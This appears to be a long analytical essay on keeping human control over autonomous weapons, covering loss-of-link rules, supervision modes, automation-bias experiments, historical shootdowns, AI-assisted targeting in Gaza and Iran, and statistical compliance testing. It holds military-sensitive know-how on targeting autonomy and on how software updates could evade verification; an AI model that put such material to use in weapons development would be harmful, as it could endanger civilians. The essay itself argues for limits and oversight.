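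When jamming cuts a drone's link, finishing an attack that the operator has already approved still counts as in-the-loop operation, but switching to a similar target does not. As an illustration, if the link fails 500 metres from an army lorry that an operator has marked, a drone flying at 25 metres a second needs 20 seconds without contact to finish the attack. Sending the same drone beyond radio range to attack any lorry it finds is out-of-the-loop operation from the start, and the full set of operating limits should apply.

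A standard can separate these cases by limiting how long the drone may continue without a link and by prohibiting it from acquiring a new object:

> After loss of link, the weapon shall continue an attack for no more than 20 seconds, and only against the approved object. If it loses track of that object, it shall break off and enter its safe state.

Soldiers near the front can fairly object that if the drone breaks off whenever smoke briefly hides the lorry, the enemy can easily defeat it, and the lorry may be carrying shells that will kill their comrades. Finishing an attack can also be safer for civilians than breaking it off, since a drone with no link and no guidance may crash somewhere unintended. Both points support terminal guidance against the approved object much more than they support choosing a substitute, especially in a city such as Kyiv, where the next vehicle of similar shape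 is probably civilian.

Enforcement is the harder problem. A software update could make a drone that only completes approved attacks search for its own targets. The drone would look the same, and the impact usually destroys the evidence. Armies also have reasons to keep changing the software. Kryzhanivska cites analysts who believe that Russia's recent daytime attacks are meant to train and calibrate autonomous systems for later use. If so, a drone launched next month may behave differently from the version that was tested. The control station can at least record the software version, the image on which the operator marked the target, and the time the link failed.

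*Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* (McAuliffe, 2026) states the trend in its title. A standard that prohibited every attack after loss of link would probably not influence the armies in this war. One that allowed a weapon to complete an approved attack, if the completion was short and recorded, might have some influence, at least on a government that wants to buy from or sell to other countries that use the standard.

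### How the requirements differ between the three modes

When people have less opportunity to correct the machine, the standard must set stricter requirements for the machine and for the decisions made before it starts.

| | In the loop | On the loop | Out of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-response default | Hold fire | Fire | Fire, within the operating limits |
| Information | Evidence about each object and its surroundings, before approval | A warning of each attack, with the evidence and a countdown | A recent survey of the area and the weapon's error rates in similar places, before activation |
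| Time | Enough to review each nomination before the chance is lost | An intervention window longer than a slow but realistic stop | No time to intervene; enough time before activation to check the area |
| Limits | One approval for one engagement, with an expiry time | A cap on open engagements, plus limits on target types, area and duration | All the operating limits, with self-deactivation |
| Reliability demanded of the machine | Nominations accurate enough for careful review; near-certain refusal to fire without approval | Higher, because supervisors will miss some wrong attacks | Highest, because nobody can correct a mistake |
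| Records | The operator's display, each decision and its time | The warning, the supervisor's response and the weapon's confirmation | The limits, the reasons for them, the software version and whatever the weapon can send or preserve |
| Person answerable | The approver, for that engagement | The commander who ordered the mode, and the supervisor for attacks they could reasonably have stopped | The commander who activated the weapon, for effects they should have anticipated |

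The last row is a proposal for assigning duties within an armed force, not a statement of criminal law. In every column, the state remains responsible for what its forces do, and the people who certified the weapon are accountable for the evidence they relied on.

### Whether a machine as reliable as a person is enough

Defenders of unsupervised weapons can accept all these limits and still question why the machine should have to be better than a soldier. They can argue that the rules exist to protect people from unlawful harm, and that replacing a trained person with a machine that makes no more mistakes in the same conditions does not increase that harm. On this view, a machine that matches human reliability should be acceptable, and insisting on a human who performs worse would lead to more deaths.

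This fits the reading of IHL in which only the effects of an attack matter. It also gives engineers something to measure, since a tester can show the same images to soldiers and the software and count the mistakes.

Equal error rates do not guarantee equal harm, however, because a machine may make far more decisions. If a crew carries out ten attacks a day and 2% are mistakes, it makes one wrong attack every five days. A fleet of drones with the same error rate and 500 attacks a day makes ten wrong attacks every day. A benchmark should therefore limit the total number of mistakes as well as the rate, even though the fleet may also destroy 50 times as many military targets and perhaps shorten the war.

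Correlated errors are a more serious problem. Suppose 100 crews each meet one bus of an unfamiliar model, and each crew has a 1% chance of mistaking it for a military vehicle. If their errors are independent, they attack one bus on average, and the chance that they attack more than five is about 1 in 1,900. Now suppose 100 drones meet the buses instead, all running the same software, and there is a 1% chance that this software cannot tell the model from a military vehicle. The average is still one bus, but there is a 99% chance that the drones attack none and a 1% chance that they attack all 100.

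People's errors can be correlated too, since a hundred crews may rely on the same outdated map or false intelligence. But a crew that discovers the mistake can warn the others by radio, while drones without a link will repeat it until they reach their limits. An enemy who learns how to provoke the error can also do so repeatedly. Capping the number of drones active at once and using different identification software in different groups would reduce the danger. The benchmark therefore has to compare the worst plausible day as well as the average one.

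One objection concerns responsibility, because a drone that attacks a bus cannot explain the decision or face punishment as a soldier can. Boulanin and colleagues argue that lawful use depends partly on being able to trace a weapon's operation and effects back to the people responsible. If a commander set sensible limits and relied in good faith on an honest test report, perhaps nobody deserves punishment for the attack.

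That outcome is uncomfortable, but it isn't unique to autonomous weapons. A guided missile can also malfunction and hit a house without anyone being at fault, and the state can still owe compensation. The objection is a good reason to name an answerable person and keep records before activation, but it does not show that a reliable machine is unlawful. Some people would go further and hold that nobody should be killed unless another person decides on it, however accurate the weapon. Boulanin and colleagues urge states to clarify whether human involvement matters only because it reduces unlawful effects or also because human agency is important in itself.

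The benchmark also works only for questions whose answers testers can check, such as whether the vehicle in an image is a tank. There is no agreed answer to whether killing three bystanders to destroy the tank would be excessive, so testers cannot score a machine's judgement against a soldier's in the same way. At most, human-level reliability can justify letting a machine identify certain objects in places where a person has already judged the risk to civilians.

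Finally, it may be wrong to compare the machine alone with a person alone, because a military that has a machine as reliable as a person can often use both together. If the person catches half of the machine's wrong nominations, removing the person doubles the number of wrong attacks, even though the machine is as reliable as a human. If the person catches hardly any, removing them adds few mistakes, and responsibility is the only reason left to keep them.

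## Whether people catch the machine's errors

People can fail to catch a machine's mistakes in several ways, and a measure that corrects one failing can make another worse.

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. An operator commits an error of commission by acting on wrong output, such as approving an attack on a tractor that software has labelled a tank. An error of omission is a failure to act because the machine gave no warning. Errors of commission are the main danger for in-the-loop weapons, where an operator's mistaken approval starts the attack. Errors of omission matter more for on-the-loop weapons, because a supervisor may never look closely at an object that the software does not flag.

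Vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something rare, fades with time. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move round a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour. The supervisor of an automatic gun has a similar job. Fading vigilance is mostly a problem for on-the-loop control, because an in-the-loop weapon holds fire when its operator isn't paying attention.

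A person who loses situation awareness no longer understands what the machine is doing or what is happening around it, even while watching the screen. *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (Pearson, Dror and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people supervising automation lost situation awareness and failed to correct its errors. The danger is greatest in human-on-the-loop control and during changes of mode, when a crew that has only been watching must suddenly decide.

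Algorithm aversion, the opposite fault, is rejecting good advice because a machine gave it. It probably does the most damage in human-in-the-loop systems, where a crew may refuse to engage an incoming missile that the system correctly nominated as a target. In human-on-the-loop systems, a supervisor may stop a gun from firing at a valid target. Aversion may also lead a crew to shoot down an airliner that the software had correctly identified.

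Out-of-the-loop weapons have no operator to make these mistakes, but a commander can still put too much faith in an accuracy figure before activation.

### Experiments with unreliable advice

Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy pilot, did some of the early work on weapons. Tests of a simple aid for redirecting Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight showed a potential for automation bias, and more automation did not necessarily improve the controllers' performance. In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, Cummings (2006) warned designers that such aids can also make it unclear who is accountable. She and her colleagues suspected that time pressure makes the bias worse. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues designed a missile-planning task to test the hypothesis that people short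 of time rely more on automation to cope.

A much larger experiment offers some support for this. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, to judge from a picture whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Respondents had seven or ten seconds. An AI or a human analyst then gave advice, which was right or wrong at random, and respondents could change their answer. With AI advice, they switched about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds than in the easier ones. Difficulty depended on both the time allowed and how much of the aircraft was hidden, so the difference can't be attributed to time pressure alone.

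Horowitz and Kahn focused on what people knew about AI. They estimated that respondents with the least background in AI switched 20% of the time after AI advice, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. People who know a little about AI may therefore be more suggestible than people who know nothing about it. Switching was not always a mistake, because the advice was often right. Respondents also had good reason to take advice, since they averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in the practice rounds, when guessing would have given 2.5.

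Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) reported more alarming results in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Participants saw eight images in about five seconds, each marked with a symbol for enemy or civilian. They then saw one of the images again without its symbol and had to recall whether the symbol had meant enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and they then chose whether to fire a missile.

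In the first experiment, with 135 people, participants reversed their identification in 58.3% of the cases where the robot disagreed. In the second, with 423 people online, they did so in 67.3%. The first group's initial answers were right 72.1% of the time, but only 53.8% of their final answers were right after the robot disagreed. The second group's accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, which is lower than the 50% expected from random guessing.

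The participants were not soldiers, and Holbrook and colleagues did not design the task to resemble real target identification. The task's most important feature is that the decisive evidence was gone by the time the robot spoke. The result is therefore most relevant to an operator who sees a label and little else, and less relevant to one who can look at the vehicle again.

Pearson and colleagues, who include a researcher from Britain's defence laboratory, asked 295 online participants to judge whether 80 faces were real or computer-generated. Participants could keep looking at each face as they decided, and received guidance that was wrong for half the faces. On average, they agreed with 30.3 of the 40 correct suggestions and 17.3 of the 40 wrong ones. It made no significant difference whether they were told the guidance came from an AI or from people.

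Those figures overstate the influence of the guidance. In an earlier study without guidance, people classified such faces correctly about 67% of the time, so on their own they would have agreed with roughly 27 of the correct suggestions and 13 of the wrong ones. The guidance changed about four answers for the better and four for the worse. Wrong suggestions did reduce accuracy, but far less than in the robot experiments.

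Experts can miss the machine's errors too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
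|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience clearly helped, but even the most experienced radiologists did much worse when the suggestion was wrong. They had the image in front of them throughout, so showing people the evidence is not always enough for them to catch an error. This may be because grading a mammogram takes judgement and a plausible suggestion is hard to disprove. Identifying a half-hidden vehicle may be similar.

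### What changes when the participants are soldiers

The 2025 and 2026 studies with military participants had more mixed results. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the aircraft task with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. They focused on the easier rounds, in which respondents could check the advice against a guide. When the AI was wrong, the cadets switched to its answer in an estimated 8.3% of cases, compared with 18.2% for the public.

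That is encouraging, although it doesn't prove that military training made the difference. The cadets were volunteers, knew more about AI and took part in 2025, three years after the public sample. They were also better at the task, getting 77% correct during practice against the public's 52%, but the gap remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for this. The experiment did not cover errors of omission, and measuring switching leaves out cases in which a cadet was already wrong and the AI agreed.

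Kahn and colleagues also report that respondents in both groups failed to follow correct advice in about 45% of rounds, which the paper classifies as algorithm aversion. That figure probably overstates the problem. The cadets' total of 516 rounds is close to the number of all easier rounds with AI advice, so the count seems to include people who already had the right answer and had no reason to switch.

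Better evidence of aversion comes from Israel. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) describes two experiments with a replica of an AI system that helps select targets. 2,015 Israeli military personnel took part, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, especially if they expected many civilian casualties. He and his colleagues found no automation bias.

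Shereshevsky rightly objects to commentators who treat rubber-stamping as proven. But reluctance to approve strikes doesn't show that people can detect errors. An officer who trusts all of the machine's recommendations less will refuse some good ones along with the bad. Participants in an experiment also don't face pressure from a commander to clear the queue faster.

In 2024, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues tested detection more directly in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*. They showed 81 Australian trainee officers short films of a person approaching friendly troops and asked them to shoot only if the person showed hostile intent. Some films carried AI labels, which could be right or wrong. The labels had no significant effect on whether trainees made the correct decision, even in a second group that saw darkened and blurred footage.

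Correct labels did not significantly help the trainees either, which makes their apparent resistance to wrong labels less encouraging. Many trainees evidently mistook one prop, an oddly shaped camera, for a weapon. For a person in military clothing, in clear footage with a wrong label, the researchers' model estimated a 94% chance of a correct decision if the person held a rifle and 32% if the person held the camera. Trainees also remained confident when they were wrong.

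The lack of an observed effect is weak evidence that there is none, because only 27 people saw the blurred films, too few to rule out a moderate effect. The clips lasted 20 seconds, and some trainees felt no urgency. Many said they stopped trusting the AI after its first visible mistake, but a fielded system may go weeks without one.

That difference affects nearly all these experiments, because their designers made the AI wrong in a large share of cases, often half, to get enough errors to study. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. If so, operators may watch a more accurate machine less closely, and some laboratory results overstate how often people would catch rare errors. But real consequences could make people more careful.

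### The Patriot and Vincennes shootdowns

The best-known failures in combat show that either trusting or overriding a machine can be fatal. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. The system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and its equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had received no reply from the jet.

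A British inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and that the army trained such crews to react quickly and trust the system. A minute is several times longer than operators have to intervene with a ship's gun. The crew used that minute to confirm what the screen already showed, and they had lost contact with the wider network, which might have contradicted the screen.

In April another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. By later accounts, an officer responding to a false missile track ordered the launchers to "ready" without intending an attack, but the battery was in automatic mode and fired. The officer had lost situation awareness and did not realise what the order would do. Horowitz and Kahn describe the two shootdowns as a cascade of human and machine failures, made easier by an organisational habit of defaulting to automated settings.

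On 3 July 1988 the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser in the Persian Gulf, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. Kahn and colleagues present this as a case in which the Aegis combat system correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected its output. The Navy's own investigation supports the slightly narrower claim that the ship's recorded data showed an aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code, while members of the crew reported that it was descending and linked it with a military code.

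The captain had less than four minutes to decide, and the ship was also fighting Iranian gunboats. The crew seem to have misread the data more than distrusted the computer, so "algorithm aversion" does not quite describe what happened. They expected an attack and interpreted what they saw accordingly.

In the *Vincennes* and Tornado cases, a person decided to fire. Training crews to doubt the machine might have saved the Tornado but would not have saved the airliner. Both crews lacked a clear display of the conflict between their beliefs and other evidence.

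### The pace of approvals in Gaza and Iran

The Israeli military used AI-based systems, including Gospel and Lavender, to help generate targets in Gaza. Accounts differ on how carefully people checked the results. In April 2024, +972 Magazine quoted unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants, and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to check that the target was a man. The Israeli military denied that the system identifies militants by itself. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said that analysts examine targets independently.

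Kahn and colleagues think the reports that reviews lasted seconds were probably wrong. Citing later reporting in the Washington Post, they say the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders had chosen to accept. If so, operators were not necessarily biased, but errors could still get through. A commander who accepts nominations that are 90% likely to be correct has accepted about one mistake in ten before an operator reviews any. Without the records of individual approvals, nobody outside the Israeli military can determine how much checking followed.

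The time alone would not show whether the operator could catch an error, either. Twenty seconds might be enough to confirm that a launcher is still in an empty field, if the operator has a live picture. It is far too short to determine whether a named man belongs to an armed group and who else lives in his building, unless somebody else has already done that work.

Accounts of the 2026 strikes on Iran also tend to confuse the speed of the whole targeting process with the time spent approving individual strikes. Kahn and colleagues report that US Central Command made extensive use of the Maven Smart System, targeting software that grew out of Project Maven. The system reportedly brought commanders information in minutes that had once taken hours or days, and helped the United States attack thousands of targets in a short period. These reports cover the whole process and do not show how long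 anyone spent approving a particular strike.

CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* mentions some 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. That average would be alarming only if one person had approved all the targets that day. Dozens of teams may have worked at the same time, and planners may have prepared many of the targets months before.

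A deadly strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, added to public concern about the Pentagon's use of AI in targeting. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). This criticism does not establish that AI caused the strike. CIGI refers to later reporting that attributed one incident to outdated intelligence rather than AI.

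Human review may not catch errors caused by outdated intelligence. If a file lists a building as a barracks years after it became a school, the software and the person approving the strike may both rely on that file. The reviewer can catch the mistake only if the review includes new information, such as a recent picture.

An article in War on the Rocks distinguishes automation bias from a related failure. A commander with automation bias sees several possible targets and gives too much weight to the one the machine recommends. But software that ranks and filters targets may remove the alternatives before the commander sees them, and scepticism about its top recommendation will not reveal what it left out. The article attributes this failure to institutions that value speed and volume over deliberation. This seems fair, since a careful operator in such an institution may look slow.

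AI can greatly increase the number of targets available to attack, and more attacks mean more mistakes even if the error rate stays constant. In Shereshevsky's illustration, human analysts find 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system finds 50 a day, or more than 18,000 a year.

### When people do catch errors

People have sometimes caught serious machine errors. In September 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov was on duty when a satellite warning system reported five American nuclear missiles. He told his superiors it was a false alarm, reasoning that a real first strike would involve far more missiles and that ground radars had not confirmed the attack. The satellites had in fact detected sunlight reflecting off clouds.

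Petrov did not control any weapons, and his superiors might have doubted the warning anyway, so nobody can be certain he prevented a war. But unlike the Patriot crew, he knew something about how an attack would look and could compare the warning with a separate source. Such knowledge is no use without the authority to act on it. The captain of a frigate near the *Vincennes* later wrote that he had judged the Iranian airliner to be no threat, but he did not command the ship that fired.

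The public record almost certainly underrepresents cases in which an operator correctly rejected a bad target nomination, because a mistaken attack leaves wreckage and often leads to an inquiry, while a rejection is recorded only in a log. Researchers therefore cannot work out from famous accidents how often people catch errors.

People also make deadly mistakes without automation. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes ordering his US Army Rangers to fire during a 2009 battle in Afghanistan. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm that an enemy was approaching, but the shots wounded two of his own men. He opposes letting machines make such decisions, but believes that an AI that flagged contradictions between the reports might have changed the outcome.

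Researchers have tested several ways to help people catch a machine's errors, though mostly outside the military:

- **Deciding first.** *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, which reports experiments on matching faces, found a steep drop in performance when the AI was wrong. It points to preliminary evidence that people rely less on bad advice if they make their own decision before seeing it.
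- **Making people think.** Holbrook and colleagues cite a study of meal planning in which prompts for deliberate analysis reduced overtrust. They suggest a period of reflection before the advice appears, or showing it only on request.
- **Warning about errors.** *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* compared people who learned the AI's error rate with people who learned its success rate and people who learned neither. As its title states, a warning reduced the tendency to pick up the AI's bias.
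- **Showing the evidence.** In the Israeli experiments, more detailed information closed the gap between trust in the software and trust in human officers.

Deciding first is not enough, because participants in the robot experiments decided first and still reversed most of their answers when the robot disagreed. The West Point cadets also decided first, but they could check the picture against a guide and rarely gave way to wrong advice. The comparison is rough, since the people and tasks differed, but it suggests that a first judgement helps mainly when the operator has some way to check it.

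Explanations call for similar caution. The Israeli result shows that they can increase trust in software, which helps only when the software is reliable. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can encourage misplaced trust. The better designs prompt users to verify the output themselves.

Accurate information about testing also seems to influence people. The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser, human or AI, was described as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when it was described as still being tested. The public sample made almost no distinction between the two. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* recommends qualification standards for users' understanding of a system, and notes that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots.

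Asking operators how sure they are is a poor substitute for testing whether they catch errors. In an experiment on detecting undersea threats, *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* found that tired participants became more confident in their false alarms. Automatic cues did not improve detection when participants were alert, but detection with the cues did not worsen with fatigue. Operators' stated distrust of a machine may also be a poor guide to how much they rely on it. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical advice in military decisions, participants often wrote that a computer had no moral understanding, and none mentioned following it blindly. People may not know, or may not admit, how far advice has swayed them.

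None of these studies measured whether a countermeasure helped serving operators stop more wrong attacks over a long shift in which the machine made errors as rarely as a good system would. A ministry could reasonably adopt one of these countermeasures, but its benefit in service would be unproven.

### What a standard can assume about the operator

A standard should not assume that an operator will catch any particular share of the software's errors. Suppose software nominates 100 targets, ten of them wrongly, and five operators review the nominations in turn.

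| Operator | Wrong attacks approved | Correct nominations refused |
|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 10 | 0 |
| Catches two errors | 8 | 5 |
| Catches eight errors | 2 | 5 |
| Catches eight errors by being generally suspicious | 2 | 40 |
| Refuses everything | 0 | 90 |

All five satisfy a rule that a human must approve each attack. The first adds nothing except a delay, and the last makes the weapon useless. The two who catch eight errors protect civilians equally well, but a commander would soon replace the suspicious one, or order that operator to approve more. A standard therefore needs evidence about both columns, and it should not let a manufacturer count on a human check that nobody has measured:

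> The safety analysis shall not credit the operator with preventing wrong attacks beyond the level that representative operators have achieved in trials.

The evidence also has to come from conditions similar to actual use. Among the radiologists, the gap between the least and most experienced was about 26 percentage points when the advice was wrong, so a result from veteran crews would be a bad guide to how conscripts perform. Earlier results would also be a bad guide if an armed service shortened the time for each review or replaced a live picture with a map symbol. Such changes may remove most of the protection that operators provided, even if the weapon's software stays the same.

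Training should include plausible mistakes by the software, because a crew that has only seen it succeed has no practice in disagreeing with it. However, the Australian trainees' loss of trust suggests that one glaring error can make people trust the software too little. Instructors could mix a few subtle errors into long, otherwise accurate exercises and tell trainees afterwards which ones they missed. They should do this on a simulator or a console that cannot fire, because a false nomination on a live weapon could kill someone.

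Finally, designers can make the checking work in both directions. Most proposals for human control treat the machine as the source of errors and the person as the safeguard, but the *Vincennes* crew needed a warning that the aircraft they believed was diving was actually climbing. A standard could require one:

> The display shall alert the operator when the recorded data contradict the operator's identification of the object.

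The alert should not block the attack, since the machine may be wrong and a missile may be seconds away. It should show the conflicting facts, such as the altitude over the past minute, as well as the software's conclusion.

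## How compliance could be tested

A manufacturer might claim that its gun stops within one second of a command and that trained supervisors catch most wrong attacks. Testers can check the first claim with instruments. The second takes far more work to check because it also depends on people.

Testers can't try every situation. According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), weather, terrain, traffic, threats and friendly forces could easily combine in billions or trillions of ways. Simplified tests can cover many of these combinations, while realistic trials are slow and expensive and cover very few. The department recommends starting with large batches of simple tests and using the results to choose which realistic trials to run.

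### From drawings to live trials

The least expensive way to test compliance is to inspect the design. An engineer can trace the circuit from the stop control to the firing mechanism and check whether it passes through the targeting computer.

Analysts can also use System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a safety engineering method, to examine how each command might go wrong. They consider four possibilities: nobody gives the command, somebody gives it when they shouldn't, it comes at the wrong time, or it lasts too long or too short a time. For a stop command, examples include a supervisor who never presses the control, an accidental press that disarms a ship under attack, a command that arrives after the gun has fired, and a stop that lapses while the friendly helicopter is still in range.

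The Department of Defense describes a 2023 case study by Bowers and Thomas, in which a team analyzed an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network before its flight tests. Although the aircraft had already been through the mandatory safety processes, the team found 50 more safety-critical issues, including unclear procedures for handing control between the human and the software, and made 49 changes to the test procedures. Inspection and analysis can therefore find missing or badly designed safeguards cheaply, but they can't show that a safeguard in the design works in the finished weapon.

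Next, engineers can check that the software moves the weapon from one state to another only as its design allows. The armed drone described earlier had six states, from searching to aborted, and its table allowed ten of the 30 possible moves between them. A model checker is a program that works through every sequence of events in a simplified copy of the software. It can look for any sequence in which the drone makes one of the 20 forbidden moves or releases a missile without a valid approval.

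This can find mistakes that ordinary trials would probably miss. Suppose the software confirms that an approval is valid, spends a tenth of a second preparing the missile, and releases it without checking again. If the operator withdraws the approval during that tenth of a second, the drone releases the missile anyway. A tester who withdrew approvals at random moments in a 60-second engagement would expose this fault about once in 600 attempts.

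A formal proof covers only the model and the rules that engineers wrote down. Nobody can write a formal rule for what a tank looks like from every angle, so a model checker might prove that a drone attacks only objects labelled "tank" without proving that the labels are correct. It also can't show that the person who gave a valid approval looked at the screen.

To test a supervised weapon, testers need real operators at simulated consoles. A simulator can present hundreds of engagements a day, including ones that would be too dangerous to stage outdoors, such as an airliner crossing the path of a missile attack. Testers can measure how long operators take and what they miss. For an unsupervised weapon, they should test the commander instead. They could give the commander a map and traffic figures, then check whether the operating limits the commander enters keep the expected number of mistakes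 below the permitted maximum.

A simulator is only as good as its images, sensors and radio delays. The people using it also know that nobody will die.

In fault trials, testers use the same consoles but deliberately break something:

- **Delayed video.** They delay the picture by one, three and five seconds without telling the operator. This shows whether the display reports the delay, and at what point operators start approving attacks they would have refused with a live picture.
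- **Loss of link.** They cut the link at every stage of an engagement, especially just before firing, and later restore it with old commands still in the queue.
- **Wrong nominations.** They label a tractor as a tank and see who notices.

Testers should also combine faults, because an operator who can spot a wrong label in live video may miss it when the video lags. These trials still cover only faults that someone thought of, so the department recommends adversarial testing, in which a team plays the enemy and keeps looking for new weaknesses.

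Live trials test the real weapon, radio and crew outdoors. They can begin with stand-ins for the weapon, and the department's examples range from a foam hobby aircraft to a modified fighter. Only a live trial shows whether a supervisor with cold hands, glare on the screen and a weak signal can stop the real weapon in time. But a test range has no real civilians, and a crew might complete only 20 engagements in a week.

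Because field trials are so few, they are best used to check the simulator. If supervisors take 9 seconds to react in the simulator and 13 in the field, the simulator probably leaves something out, and every test result that relied on its timing is too optimistic. Engineers then have to correct the simulator and repeat those tests.

### What current manuals ask for

The American guidebook recommends different tests for the three modes. For a weapon that waits for approval, testers should concentrate on whether the interface explains the system's recommendations and lets people make informed decisions. For a supervised weapon, they should check whether it detects anomalies and alerts people, and whether people respond effectively. For an unsupervised weapon, they should check whether it operates reliably within the commander's intent. The Department of Defense acknowledges that its measures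 for teams of people and machines are "not yet comprehensive or mature".

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) is stricter because its procedures are mandatory unless an official approves an exception. It covers operational testing, the stage at which typical users try a weapon in realistic conditions. Testers must evaluate the system's response time, whether users can predict and interpret its actions, and whether users can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. Testers must also withhold one set of test data from the developers so that they cannot tune the software to the test. That set must include examples unlike those the software learned from.

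These are the right things to measure, but the manual sets no pass marks, such as how often or how quickly users must notice unexpected behaviour. It also excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until test procedures for them mature, so it doesn't cover the kind of model at the centre of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

British guidance is more general, because JSP 936 leaves the details to each project team. Boardman and McNeish treat the NATO group's six dimensions of human control as matters of degree, which is a useful start for measuring them, though theirs is a research paper rather than a test manual. Time to decide is probably the easiest dimension to measure and freedom of choice the hardest. Boardman and McNeish also recommend a fresh assessment when separate systems become parts of a larger one.

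CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025) warns that technical measures of a system may not correlate with its performance in operations. Software that labels 98% of test images correctly could still be a poor aid to a crew if its mistakes are the ones people find hardest to spot.

An independent body also has to do the testing. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, reported in June 2026 that staff at the Pentagon's independent testing office had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the office had lost nearly 100 civilian posts.

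The office's oversight list in February 2026 included only 15 of roughly 110 active programmes on one fast-track route, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). These figures cover weapons of every kind, and an armed service may still test its own programmes that aren't on the list. But the service also wants the weapons, so it has a reason to be lenient.

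### How many trials are enough

If the true failure rate of a stop command is *p*, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row, with no failures, is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers can find the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%, and treat any higher failure rate as ruled out with 95% confidence. For small failure rates, the answer is close to a simple formula:

> 95% upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of clean trials

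If a stop command works in all of 100 trials, testers can rule out a failure rate above about 3% with 95% confidence. Showing that it fails less than 1% of the time takes 299 trials without a failure, and showing that it fails less than 0.1% of the time takes about 3,000. A test that allows any failures needs more trials.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials with no failures | Trials with one failure | Trials with two failures |
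|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,700 | about 6,300 |

Testers must choose the number of permitted failures before they start. A weapon that fails exactly 1% of the time has about a one in 20 chance of passing the 299-trial test by luck. If the manufacturer may start again after each failed attempt and report only the success, the weapon is more likely than not to pass within 14 attempts. The standard should require manufacturers to report every trial, including any series they abandoned.

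A good weapon can also fail the test by chance. One that fails 0.5% of the time, half the permitted rate, has only about a 22% chance of passing the test that allows no failures. Allowing two failures in 628 trials raises its chance to about 39%. To be fairly sure of passing, a manufacturer has to build a weapon that is much more reliable than required.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble actual use. If testers press a button 299 times in a quiet laboratory, the tests mostly show that it works there. If they spread the trials evenly over ten conditions, including heavy rain, each condition gets about 30. A fault that blocks 5% of commands in heavy rain then has about a one in five chance of going unnoticed.

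For a stop control, the limit should apply separately to every condition in which the weapon may operate, so ten conditions would require 2,990 trials without a failure. Automated equipment could run most of these overnight, because sending a command and timing the response doesn't require a person. Trials with operators are much harder to repeat that many times.

### Measuring what the human adds

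To measure an operator's contribution, testers need to know how many wrong nominations and how many correct ones the operator refuses, and what would have happened without the operator. In the illustrative figures below, the software makes 1,000 nominations, of which 50 are wrong. Both crews refuse 4% of the correct nominations.

| | Wrong attacks | Correct attacks | Share of attacks that are wrong |
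|---|---|---|---|
| No operators | 50 | 950 | 5.0% |
| Crew that refuses 10% of wrong nominations | 45 | 912 | 4.7% |
| Crew that refuses 60% of wrong nominations | 20 | 912 | 2.1% |

The weaker crew prevents five wrong attacks and 38 correct ones. This is little better than refusing 4% of all nominations at random, which would leave the share of wrong attacks at 5.0%. The logs would record 43 refusals by the weaker crew and 68 by the stronger one, but not which refusals were right.

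In real operations, nobody knows reliably which target nominations were wrong, so testers have to plant known errors. They should take these from mistakes the software made in earlier trials, because obvious errors, such as a cow labelled as a tank, would make operators look more careful than they are.

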